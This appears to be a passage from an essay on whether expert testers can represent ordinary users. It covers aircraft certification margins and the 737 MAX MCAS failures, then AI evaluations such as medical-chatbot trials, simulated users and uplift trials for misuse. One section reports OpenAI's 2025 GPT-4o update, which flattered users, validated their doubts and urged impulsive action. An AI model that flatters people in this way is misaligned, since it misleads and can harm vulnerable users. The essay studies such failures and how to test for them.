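On the same assumptions, a pilot who begins to stop one second late uses about 130 of the 154 metres. The FAA explicitly says the allowance is for carrying out the procedure and includes no extra time to decide at V1. A crew that hesitates there may still stop in time, but the calculated distance doesn't guarantee it.

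The change also didn't apply to every aircraft at once. A new version of an older design can sometimes keep the rules that applied to the original. Two airliners built in the same year may therefore have different allowances for the same pilots.

### The 60% rule for landings

For landings, the FAA has engineers allow at least one second between touchdown and the first braking action, and at least one more before each further action. An airline rule adds a much larger margin by letting an airliner take off only if its landing distance at the destination is at most 60% of the runway length. The rule was already in force in the 1950s and still applies to jets under section 121.195 of the airline operating rules. If the landing distance in the flight manual is 1,500 metres, the runway must be at least 1,500 ÷ 0.6 = 2,500 metres, which leaves 1,000 metres to spare.

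Only part of the 1,000 metres is a correction for skill. When the Civil Aeronautics Board, which then made the American rules, issued the jet standards in 1957, it acknowledged that landings had always been treated "in a highly empirical fashion". One margin covered both temperature and other operational factors, so a long touchdown and hot weather may both use up the same spare runway.

The published landing distance can also assume an uncomfortably hard landing. Where the 60% rule applies, the FAA lets a manufacturer calculate the distance for a 3.5-degree approach and a touchdown at eight feet per second, which is steeper and harder than the usual test landing. In the FAA's worked example, an aircraft passes through a height of 50 feet at about 130 knots and covers another 1,100 feet before touching down. With a three-degree approach and a touchdown at three feet per second, the same equations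 give about 1,620 feet. A pilot who lands more gently can therefore use about 520 feet more runway without making a mistake.

### Limits on force

Strength is the easiest of the three qualities in section 25.143 to measure, and the eCFR lists limits on how much force a pilot may have to use. For a short effort, pushing or pulling the control wheel may take up to 75 pounds (about 34 kilograms) with two hands or 50 with one. Turning the wheel may take up to 50 pounds with two hands or 25 with one, and pressing a rudder pedal may take up to 150. For a sustained effort, the limits fall to 10 pounds for pushing or pulling, 5 for turning and 20 for the rudder. Regulators have lowered at least one of these limits, since a 1959 rule allowed 180 pounds on the rudder in an engine-failure test.

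A limit in pounds protects any pilot who can exert that much force, however strong the test pilot is. But the test still depends partly on the test pilot's judgement, because the FAA calls for measurement when the forces seem excessive, and a strong pilot may be slow to think they are.

Controls can also be so light that a pilot needs exceptional skill to avoid overstressing the aircraft. The FAA generally accepts an aircraft if the pilot has to pull with at least 50 pounds of force in a steady manoeuvre to reach the aircraft's structural limit. There is no similar table for skill or alertness.

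### Asking how hard it was

For skill, the FAA relies mainly on the test pilot's opinion. It describes compliance with most of section 25.143 as "primarily a qualitative determination by the pilot". For aircraft with electronic flight controls, it has made that opinion more systematic by using three ratings:

- **Satisfactory:** the pilot meets the full standard with routine effort and attention.
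- **Adequate:** the pilot can continue the flight and land safely, but has to work harder and may not fly as precisely.
- **Controllable:** the aircraft isn't fit to continue and land in its present state, but the pilot can bring it back to a safe condition.

These ratings correspond to bands on the Cooper-Harper scale, a ten-point scale test pilots have long used to describe how much they must compensate for an aircraft's faults.

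The handling rating an aircraft needs depends on how likely the situation is. In one of the FAA's examples, an aircraft is cruising where a fairly gentle pull on the controls would make the wings start to buffet. With everything working, its handling must be satisfactory in normal manoeuvres. After an improbable failure of the system that helps stabilise it, its handling need only be adequate. If the pilot also has to make more extreme manoeuvres, it need only be controllable. This is a reasonable way to limit total risk, but it allows the aircraft to be hardest to fly in the emergencies that line pilots have practised least.

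Ratings are especially important in tests for pilot-induced oscillation, which happens when the pilot's corrections fall out of step with the aircraft's movements and make them worse. The rules already limited several features that contribute to it, but incidents in service convinced the FAA that an aircraft could meet the numerical limits and still handle badly. At least three trained test pilots now carry out demanding tasks, such as following a target that moves unpredictably. If pilots could learn the target's movements, they might compensate without realising it and hide the fault.

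The pilots' ratings decide whether the aircraft complies. Engineers also record how accurately the pilots follow the target, to check that everyone is trying equally hard, but they don't count accuracy as proof of compliance. An expert may get a perfect accuracy score in a poor aircraft by working very hard, and the ratings help because the pilot can report that effort.

### Why experts fly the tests

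Other pilots may fly these oscillation tests and comment on them, but the FAA wants the formal result to come from trained test pilots. There are good reasons for using experts, even though the aircraft is for line pilots.

Some flight tests are so dangerous that no airline would want its crews to practise them in a new aircraft. To find the lowest speed at which some airliners can leave the ground, the test pilot raises the nose until the tail drags along the runway. The FAA has accepted tail contact for about half the time the aircraft takes to accelerate from 96% to 100% of its lift-off speed. For the most severe brake test, the crew taxis a heavily loaded aircraft for at least three miles, with three full stops. They then accelerate and stop using brakes with no more than a tenth of their permitted wear left. A fire is acceptable if it stays within the wheels, tyres and brakes and needs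 no firefighting for five minutes. For handling tests that are too dangerous even for test pilots, the FAA accepts a realistic simulator with a moving cockpit.

Experts can also repeat a manoeuvre precisely. To measure the airborne part of a landing, a manufacturer normally needs at least six landings at different weights, all flown at nearly the same speed and angle. If each pilot crossed the runway threshold at a different speed, engineers could not easily separate the effect of weight from the effect of the pilot. Experts outperform ordinary pilots by a fairly consistent margin, so it makes sense to correct their results by adding seconds or metres. An erratic pilot would have to make many more flights, and the results would still be hard to interpret.

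Test pilots are also better than line pilots at working out what is wrong with an aircraft. A line pilot can report that it is tiring to fly, but a test pilot can often identify which control responds too slowly and under what conditions. After the A380's first engine cuts went badly, Airbus had to find out what to change.

### Can an expert imagine being less skilled?

A pilot with years of experience on many types of aircraft makes small corrections without noticing them, and so finds it hard to imagine flying without them. In its oscillation tests, the FAA tries to prevent this "inadvertent pilot compensation". Using three test pilots reduces the influence of any one pilot's habits, but pilots with similar training may all find the same difficult task easy.

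Measured corrections don't require anyone to imagine being a line pilot in an emergency. The test pilot waits three seconds, an engineer adds 154 metres, and another crew can check the result. Both corrections would stay the same even if every test pilot greatly overestimated line pilots.

This is a good reply, but somebody still had to choose the numbers. The FAA writes that the one-second minimum "has been found practical", which suggests it was based more on experience than on a study of how quickly airline crews react. The two-second allowance became much less generous in 1998, although line pilots presumably reacted no faster than before. Years of safe flying partly support the numbers, but can't show how much any one margin contributes to safety. It would also be unwise to rely on numbers alone, since they didn't reveal the oscillations that led regulators to ask for more pilot ratings.

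Delays and margins help a crew that does what the test pilot did but does it later, and may do nothing for one that misunderstands the failure and takes the wrong action. The deliberately bad take-offs cover a few wrong actions. Beyond those, the manufacturer has to predict how pilots will respond, and for the 737 MAX it predicted wrongly.

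## What the 737 MAX showed about expert pilots as stand-ins

Boeing's 737 MAX entered airline service in May 2017, two months after the FAA approved its design. Less than two years later, two of the aircraft had crashed, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor had triggered software that pushed the nose down. Boeing had considered that this software might act when it shouldn't, predicted how pilots would respond, and tried it in a simulator. Three airline crews encountered the fault in service, and none responded as Boeing had predicted.

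### How MCAS worked

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the American accident investigator, took part in the inquiries into both crashes. According to its *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tend to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Boeing addressed this partly with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse this with trim switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again. They could also use two cutout switches between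 their seats to disconnect the motor that moved the stabiliser.

The aircraft has two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on any flight. One bad sensor could therefore trigger MCAS repeatedly, as the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing had also taken MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so before the first crash, line pilots didn't know it existed.

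### Four assumptions and a simplified test

To decide how dangerous an unwanted MCAS movement would be, Boeing used four assumptions that it applied to all its aircraft:

- Pilots would readily recognise the movement and could counter it by using the controls in the normal way.
- Countering it would not take exceptional skill or strength.
- The pilot would act immediately to relieve the extra force on the controls, for instance by re-trimming.
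- Trained crews would follow the procedure they had memorised.

The NTSB found these assumptions consistent with the FAA's rules and guidance. The second is almost word for word a requirement in those rules, which a manufacturer is supposed to show that its aircraft meets. Once Boeing had listed it as an assumption, there was less reason to look for evidence that it was true.

On this basis Boeing rated the fault "major" in normal flight, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A major fault may increase the crew's workload or reduce their control of the aircraft, but it shouldn't cause a crash. The rating determines how much protection the design needs, and according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, this one was too low to require a second sensor. Boeing's prediction about pilots therefore also affected how many sensors the design required. A Boeing official later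 told the American Airlines pilots' union that "the function and trained pilot are part of the system".

Boeing tried the fault on its own test pilots in an engineering simulator in 2016, according to Aerospace America. The engineers made the stabiliser move as far and as fast as MCAS would move it. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control column grow heavier and watched the nose drop.

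The engineers did not simulate the faulty sensor. In flight, a false angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the wing is about to stall. It also makes the captain's speed and altitude readings disagree with the other side's. Boeing told the NTSB that it was studying how pilots respond to an MCAS movement, whatever the cause. But the cause determines what else happens in the cockpit, and so how easily a pilot can recognise the problem.

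The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure quotes a December 2015 email in which a Boeing engineer asked whether a single sensor failure could mislead MCAS. In June 2016 another engineer asked what would happen if the angle of attack was wrong, and a colleague replied, incorrectly, that MCAS would shut down at once. According to notes from a meeting a week later, participants recognized that the stick shaker would also react to such a failure. They took this as a reason not to redesign MCAS, whose effect they considered small in comparison.

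People at the same meeting discussed a complaint from a test pilot who had found MCAS undoing his trim inputs during a low-speed manoeuvre. One engineer had written that he didn't think this was a safety matter, except that a pilot might fight MCAS and gradually end up "in a large mistrim". Boeing's engineers and test pilots also judged that repeated MCAS movements were no worse than a single one. Indonesian investigators later tested this in a simulator and found that after two uncorrected movements, the control column was too heavy to move.

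### What three crews did

The first crew known to have encountered the fault, on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, landed safely. The aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees too high. The captain's stick shaker activated as the nose came up for take-off and continued for the rest of the flight. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and this happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself. The captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return and turned it off again. The crew then trimmed by hand until they landed.

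On the aircraft's next flight, on 29 October 2018, a different crew had the same false reading and the same warnings. They asked air traffic control what their altitude and speed were. Over the last six minutes MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the pilots trimmed it back up each time, but not completely the last few times. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

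Nine days after that crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add more detail to the procedure for a runaway stabiliser, one that keeps moving by itself. It told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew met the fault just after take-off from Addis Ababa, with the left sensor reading 59 degrees higher than the right. The captain reversed only part of the stabiliser's first movement and all of its second, so the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down. The crew talked about the cutout switches and apparently used them. This left the trim where it was, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. The flight recorder shows two brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before the crash, which suggests that somebody had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS moved the stabiliser again, and the aircraft dived into the ground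 with 157 people on board.

Pilots had to work out which switch to flip while the control column was shaking and their instruments gave conflicting readings. Boeing's assumption about skill was true only in the narrow sense that anyone can flip a switch. The crew that landed safely worked through three checklists, including the runaway stabiliser procedure. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. It recommended that when manufacturers assume pilots will respond immediately and correctly to a fault, the FAA require them to consider every alert that might accompany it.

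### The pilot who took more than ten seconds

Boeing had seen a pilot respond too slowly six years before the first crash. On 1 November 2012, a Boeing engineer emailed colleagues about recent simulator sessions in which the stabiliser ran away during a wind-up turn, a turn that the pilot keeps tightening. One test pilot, working closely with the other crew member, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. Boeing assumed, based on FAA guidance, that a line pilot would need the same time. The four-second figure probably combines one second for noticing a failure with the three-second wait used in autopilot tests.

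The other test pilot took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switch and found the condition "catastrophic", which in certification normally means the loss of the aircraft. The engineer asked whether pilots who knew about MCAS would respond quickly enough, or whether Boeing should assume that "not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough" and raise the rating to catastrophic.

Boeing didn't raise it. Between 2015 and 2018, six internal documents setting out the requirements for MCAS reported the result in almost the same words. According to these documents, a "typical" reaction time was about four seconds, and a crew that took more than ten seconds to react could not stop the aircraft from going too fast. Only two pilots took part in the session described in the email, so calling one of them typical was a judgement about which pilot to believe.

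At least four of the people who prepared, approved or received these documents were authorised representatives, meaning Boeing employees who also did certification work for the FAA. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no sign that any of them told the FAA about the result, and Boeing could find no record of having shared the documents with it. As far as the committee could tell, the airlines and their pilots didn't know either. The programme's general manager, Keith Leverkuhn, and its chief engineer, Michael Teal, also said they had not known. Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its harsher judgements are their opinions, but its account of the test comes from Boeing's emails and documents.

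Teal told the committee he had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. Stephen Dickson, the head of the FAA, gave a similar answer and noted that pilots trained for it. Both answers overlook what happened in the test, where a professional test pilot tried to intervene but was too late.

A test pilot's failure is much stronger evidence about how airline crews would perform than a success is, and this pilot had an easier task than the crews. He was in a simulator for a session about this kind of fault, and if the session resembled Boeing's other tests, he had no stick shaker or conflicting airspeed readings to distract him.

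One failure among two pilots is still little evidence, since it is compatible with a failure rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%. The session also involved a tightening turn, whereas the crashes followed ordinary climbs after take-off, and Boeing had rated the fault as worse in the turn ("hazardous") than in normal flight. The natural response would have been to test more pilots in more situations, as Airbus did when the A380 drifted too far on its first engine cuts. Boeing would have needed a strong reason to think the second pilot was unusual to justify designing the aircraft around the first.

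In December 2018, after the Lion Air crash, FAA staff calculated the risk of letting the MAX keep flying. They assumed that one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly. If test pilots had failed at that rate in 2012, there would have been a 2% chance that at least one of the two failed. Even with this optimistic assumption and the new instructions to pilots, the FAA predicted about 15 fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime unless Boeing changed MCAS. Crashes should rise in proportion to the share of pilots who fail, so one failure in ten would have meant about 150. The FAA expected a software fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft fly in the meantime, but a second MAX crashed that March.

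### Skill, scenario or the handling of a bad result

Putting line pilots in Boeing's simulator would probably not have been enough to prevent the crashes. They would have seen the trim wheel turning and the nose going down with nothing else wrong, which is how a runaway stabiliser is supposed to look, and most might well have dealt with it in time. Test pilots who also faced a shaking column and conflicting instruments might have been as confused as the airline crews were. Boeing never tested that combination before certification, so there is no way to know how much better its experts would have done.

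The test pilots' one important advantage was knowledge. Boeing's documents rate the fault in the turn as hazardous rather than catastrophic "with pilot training to recognize the runaway and use of teamwork". But Boeing gave line pilots no training on MCAS, because it wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from the older 737 to the MAX cheaply. The test pilots therefore stood in for a line pilot who knew something that real line pilots did not, and adding a delay to the test pilots' responses does not correct for that difference.

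Knowledge wasn't enough either. The Ethiopian crew flew after the FAA's order and apparently did use the cutout switches, but by then the aircraft was already badly out of trim. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond at once, which didn't account for a crew that chose the right switches a little late.

Of the three mistakes, Boeing's handling of the ten-second result seems the hardest to excuse. It takes some imagination to foresee which alerts will go off together and some money to recruit line pilots, but Boeing already had this bad result in writing, along with an engineer's question about what to do. A catastrophic rating would have made it hard to defend a design that depended on one sensor, since under FAA guidance quoted by the committee, no single component's failure should cause a catastrophe.

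The unrealistic scenario mattered next most. With a realistic one, even Boeing's own pilots might have found the problem without anyone having to remember a session from 2012. The test pilots' greater handling skill probably mattered least. Changing who sits in the simulator is therefore probably not the main way to fix certification, although different pilots would help with faults that depend more on skill than MCAS did.

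### Why test pilots predict line pilots poorly

The FAA later asked the Volpe Center, the Transportation Department's research centre, to review what is known about pilots' performance. In *Human Factors Information and Processes*, Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024) write that experts in any field process information differently from novices and use different strategies to diagnose a problem. A test pilot may therefore reach the right answer in a way that a line pilot wouldn't. Cardosi and colleagues concluded that test pilots can't provide the best predictions of how typical pilots behave, but found no other valid way to reliably predict what pilots do in real operations.

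The most relevant numbers they found come from simulator studies of urgent alerts, done on one aircraft in the early 1980s. Pilots took two to three seconds to notice the message, five to six to decide what to do and one to two to start doing it. Those researchers concluded that a pilot should have eight to eleven seconds to respond to an alert that requires immediate action.

On that evidence, the "slow" test pilot of 2012 was close to normal, and the one who took four seconds was unusually fast. The comparison is rough because the studies are old and their pilots were given a clear message, which MCAS did not provide. The lack of a message suggests, if anything, that pilots would take longer to recognise MCAS.

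Pilots also react much faster when they expect an event. In early simulator studies of a collision-warning system, pilots took between one and seven seconds to start moving the controls when told to climb or descend. With a later version, which alerted them to the other aircraft 40 seconds beforehand, they took less than two seconds. A test pilot who knows that a failure is coming is in a similar position to the pilots who had the early alert.

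Pilots can struggle to diagnose a problem they don't expect. A French study put 16 pilots in a simulator where the autopilot unexpectedly levelled off during a descent to keep the aircraft from going too fast. Only seven worked out what had happened and reduced speed, taking 18 seconds on average. Some of the pilots had very little experience with automation, so airline pilots might do better. Cardosi and colleagues advise treating any simulator result as the "best case", since real flights add fatigue, workload and other complications.

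The FAA's figures for pilot reaction times had little research behind them. After the crashes, the agency asked a panel from several countries' aviation authorities to review the certification of the MAX. The panel found no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on how quickly pilots recognise and react to a failure, and noted that pilots in accidents may take much longer. A later Transportation Department review, reported in AVweb's *DOT’s Third FAA Review Suggests ‘Lessons Learned’ From 737 Max*, also found that the FAA lacked measurements of pilots' reactions to abnormal situations. Manufacturers collect some of these measurements but rarely publish them. In December 2025, GAMA's guide to choosing test participants still listed the circular behind the four-second figure among its references.

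Cardosi and colleagues also interviewed ten FAA staff who work on Flight Standardization Boards. These boards decide what training pilots need for a new aircraft, and whether a pilot qualified on one type may fly a related one. Six of the staff had chaired a board and four were human factors specialists, who study how people use equipment. The staff valued the freedom to fit each evaluation to the aircraft, but they wanted more consistent methods and better records. Tests usually involved only two or three crews besides the FAA's own pilots. If a crew failed, the board had to decide whether to let them try again or discount them as an outlier, much the same decision Boeing had faced about the pilot who took ten seconds. In the past, boards made these decisions purely on expert judgement and didn't record their reasons.

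### Bringing in line pilots

Until the crashes, the FAA's guidance for these boards did not provide for test subjects from outside the agency. In March 2020 a committee advising the FAA on airline training, ACT ARC (2020), recommended adding line pilots from the airlines buying the aircraft. Its members later agreed that the FAA should be allowed to use them, but could not agree on when or how often.

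Congress settled part of the question in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Section 128 told the FAA to make sure that operational evaluations use pilots of varying experience from airlines expected to fly the aircraft. Section 119 dealt with manufacturers' assumptions about pilots. The US Code now requires these to be based on test data, analysis or another technical method of validation, and to take account of the scientific consensus on "realistic pilot response time". The requirement is sensible, but when Cardosi and colleagues looked for such data three years later, they found little that the FAA could apply directly.

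According to Aviation Week's *New FAA Policy Expands Pilot Training Evaluations*, the policy drew on procedures the FAA used when deciding whether to let the MAX return to service after a 20-month grounding, when line pilots took part alongside test pilots. The FAA first issued the policy in December 2021 and renewed it a year later in a notice, *Use of Air Carrier Pilots During Flight Standardization Board Evaluations* (2022). For any new airliner with at least 30 seats, the board's chair must ensure that the test subjects include airline pilots of varying experience. The manufacturer proposes these pilots and the FAA accepts them, which gives the manufacturer some influence over who takes the test. The pilots can attend meetings if the chair asks them to, but they don't help write the report.

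The notice also covers only these boards, which decide on training and qualifications. It doesn't require line pilots for tests that rate the danger of a fault, as Boeing's MCAS tests did. A manufacturer could therefore follow the notice and still have only test pilots try out a failure when deciding whether an aircraft needs a second sensor. Section 119 makes a decision based on such tests harder to defend, but it allows the manufacturer to validate its assumptions by analysis instead of by testing line pilots.

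The manufacturers' own guidance is more relevant to the MCAS case. GAMA (2023) reviewed the recommendations that followed the crashes and sorted them into twelve topics, including assumptions about crews, response times and representative pilots. GAMA's 2025 guide describes how to choose pilots for tests in which crews use the cockpit in realistic situations. The guide is voluntary, and a Boeing employee chaired the group that produced it.

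GAMA recommends three to five crews for a formal certification test, the same number as in European guidance. The crews should include both captains and first officers, with some pilots near the minimum flying hours for the aircraft and some with more than 3,000 hours. Line pilots are the first choice for these tests and development test pilots are the last. A test pilot who helped to design the aircraft or plan the test should not take part as a subject, because they know what is about to happen and may want the design to succeed.

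GAMA also wants participants to have enough training beforehand that nobody can blame a failure on a lack of it. This could repeat one of Boeing's mistakes, because if participants learn more about a system than airlines will later teach their pilots, the test won't show how those pilots would perform. The guide reduces this risk somewhat by warning against training that draws attention to a particular failure, since the crew may then expect it. Giving participants exactly the course that the manufacturer intends to sell would be safer still.

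### Foreign crews and other difficulties

The FAA staff whom Cardosi and colleagues interviewed welcomed American airline pilots, but several had doubts about foreign ones. In some cultures, pilots may be reluctant to criticise a design or admit that a task was hard. The FAA doesn't control their training, so a board may not know how to interpret a failure. In one study, pilots whose first language was not English took longer to respond to malfunctions because they had trouble with the technical words in an English handbook.

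These problems make a small test harder to interpret, but they are also reasons to include foreign pilots. Airlines all over the world fly Boeing's aircraft, and both of the 737 MAXs that crashed belonged to foreign airlines. If a checklist in English slows many of its users down, a test with only native speakers would make the aircraft look safer than it is. GAMA suggests including pilots from at least two or three geographical, cultural or language backgrounds where practicable, but acknowledges that not every company can afford to.

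Airline pilots are difficult to use in tests because airlines need them for scheduled flights, manufacturers want to keep new designs confidential, and each participant needs training. Long series of simulated emergencies can also tire them, damage their confidence or teach them a response that would be wrong in the aircraft they normally fly. GAMA therefore accepts substitutes, such as production test pilots who used to fly for an airline.

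### What three to five crews can show

A small test can reveal common problems but not rare ones. The table shows the chance that at least one crew fails if the crews are chosen at random, calculated the same way as the chance that at least one attacker in a crowd succeeds.

| Share of all crews who would fail | Chance that 3 crews reveal it | Chance that 5 crews reveal it | Chance that 30 crews reveal it |
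|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | 97% | Almost 100% |
| 20% | 49% | 67% | More than 99% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 96% |
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 26% |

Five successes out of five are therefore compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The bottom row uses the failure rate that the FAA assumed after the Lion Air crash. At that rate, all five crews would pass about 95% of the time, even though the FAA calculated that the problem could lead to 15 crashes. Having a 95% chance of finding it would take 299 crews, which is more than any manufacturer is going to recruit.

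MCAS was probably not a rare problem of this kind. Two of the three crews known to have faced it crashed. If two-thirds of all crews would have failed, a test of three crews in a realistic simulator would have had a 96% chance of producing at least one failure. Three flights are far too few to give a reliable rate, but they suggest that even a very small test might have caught the fault if the engineers had simulated the bad sensor.

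Engineers can also learn more from a few crews by measuring how long they take to respond, not just whether they cope. If half of all crews respond within four seconds, the chance that five crews chosen at random would all take longer is one in 32. Five slow crews would therefore be good evidence that the assumption was wrong, even if they all saved the aircraft. By this standard, the safe landing in Indonesia was also a warning, because MCAS activated several times before the crew worked out what was happening.

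Testing with low-hour pilots can also help. They are closer to the weakest qualified pilot, whom the manufacturer's claim has to cover, so their success is stronger evidence for the claim than a random crew's. But the table assumes random selection, and a manufacturer that proposes its own participants could easily end up with better pilots than average, even without meaning to.

With so few crews, a single failure is easy to dismiss, since that pilot may have been tired, badly trained or unusual. The American test for child-resistant packaging avoids this by setting in advance how many children may open the package before it fails the test. Before a simulator test, a manufacturer and an aviation authority could likewise agree how slow a response must be to count as a failure, and what they will do if one crew is that slow.

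## AI tests in which the person represented is not an expert

Most people who use an AI model want help with something like a headache or a refund, and aren't trying to break it. If a company claims its model will help them, that claim has to hold for people less skilled than the testers, much as an aircraft manufacturer's claims do. Some tests for misuse also concern non-experts, because one danger developers worry about is a beginner using a model to do something that used to require training.

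### Patients who ask a chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues compared the medical knowledge of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, with what people get out of using them. The researchers, most of them at Oxford, released the work as a preprint in April 2025, and *Nature Medicine* published it in February 2026.

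Three doctors wrote ten cases, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a patient should consider. Then 1,298 adults in the UK played the patients, most of them taking two cases. The researchers randomly assigned about three-quarters of them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and told the rest to use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

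When the researchers gave the models a whole case directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The odds were 1.76 times as high for people without the models as for people using them, which implies a rate of a little under half. The models alone chose the right next step 56.3% of the time, while people using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without them.

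People missed correct answers for two reasons. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because people had left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the necessary information. Second, people failed to pick out the right suggestion. The models offered about 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which a third were correct, and people's final lists were hardly more accurate. The models' advice also varied. When two people described the same kind of brain bleed in very similar words, one got advice to seek emergency care and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

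A researcher who pastes in the complete case acts as a perfect patient who knows which symptoms matter and mentions them all. This tester resembles the test pilot, and the resulting score is an upper limit on what ordinary patients can expect. Exam scores were no better a guide to how ordinary people would do with a model. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about the same conditions while people using it scored below 20%.

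The models in the trial date from 2024. Current ones are far better at medicine and may also be better at asking patients about symptoms they haven't mentioned. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judge how urgently a patient needs care. The models were right 63.6% of the time on exam-style questions and 70.1% on messages written the way a patient might write them, so an exam can also make a model look worse than it is. But researchers wrote those messages, and no patient had to decide what to mention or whether to follow the advice.

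The Oxford participants were not ill either. A frightened person might describe symptoms more carefully or less coherently than someone paid £2.25 for a survey. The trial doesn't show which, but the gap between 95% and 34% is too large to blame mainly on participants pretending to be ill.

### An update that users liked

Testing on real users can still fail if it measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

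According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests of a model update generally looked good before launch, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's own specialists, who spent time talking to each new model, said that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway because the user measurements were positive, and later called this the wrong decision.

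OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. This weakened the user test, which included similar ratings, because a model that training had made too agreeable would score well on them. Users may enjoy a conversation without knowing that the model would have agreed with almost anything they said.

The specialists gave the only warning, so the episode is evidence for expert judgement, but not very strong evidence. They were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy, which they didn't explicitly flag. OpenAI also doesn't say how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless. If they often had, another complaint tells the company little. The Boeing test pilot's ten-second response was a much clearer warning because it was timed.

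OpenAI concluded that it should let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user figures look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial phase for volunteers who want to give feedback. Letting experts block a launch when they notice harm makes sense, but they would be poor stand-ins for the people harmed, because someone who designs chatbots for a living is probably harder to flatter into a bad decision than a lonely person looking for encouragement.

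### Simulated users

Recruiting people is slow, so many developers have a second AI model play the user. The Oxford researchers tried this too, running 300 conversations with simulated patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, well above the figure for real people. The cases that were hard for them also didn't match the ones that were hard for people, and their success at naming conditions in each case was unrelated to people's.

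*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI agent based on GPT-5.2 with 451 people and 31 simulated users on 165 customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight or returning an order. The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. The simulated users gave all their details at once, stayed polite and rarely complained about mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and 29% of people's messages.

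More capable models were not reliably better at imitating people. When the researchers instructed one simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, some of its habits came closer to the human pattern, but the overall match got worse.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that tests with simulated users can both underestimate and overestimate how well an AI agent does with real people. On retail tasks that the agent never completed with simulated users, it succeeded 31% of the time with Americans. On tasks that it completed 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39% of the time with Americans. The first difference may be partly luck, because the researchers classed tasks as impossible after only five simulated runs each, and an agent with a modest chance of completing a task can easily fail five times. That kind of luck explains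 the second difference less well.

The agent also worked less well for some people than for others. It succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulation's predictions were less accurate for the second group. Among people aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%. An average over simulated users would hide the people for whom the product works least well, but a claim about all users has to cover them too.

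*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) also reported a large gap between 24 simulators and real users in coding and writing. Simulation is still useful for comparing many versions of a product cheaply. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing the versions with simulated users first, then giving real people a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

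### What an uplift trial measures

When testing for misuse, the developer hopes that the user will fail. Red-teaming can show that a model gives a harmful answer, but not whether someone could use that answer or could have found it with a search engine. An uplift trial compares how well people do a dangerous task, or a related one, with and without an AI model.

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend testing people with ordinary tools such as web search, the model by itself, and people with the model. The comparison with the model by itself shows whether the person contributes anything or merely passes on its output. Their main measure is a ratio:

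U = performance of people with the model ÷ performance of people without it

A U of 1 means the model made no difference, and a U of 5 means people succeeded five times as often with it. The ratio is easy to understand but doesn't show how common success is. U is 5 whether a model raises the success rate from 1% to 5% or from 19% to 95%, although the first increase adds four successful people in every hundred and the second adds 76.

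If nobody succeeds without the model and somebody succeeds with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny. In a small trial, this could also happen by chance. If 5% of people can do the task unaided, a control group of 20 will contain no successes about 36% of the time.

Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to worry more about missing a real effect than about a false alarm, because a missed effect could be catastrophic. They recommend enough participants for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would matter, such as a fivefold increase. They say researchers who want to call a model safe should show that any uplift is below a limit set beforehand, rather than rely on a result of "no significant difference".

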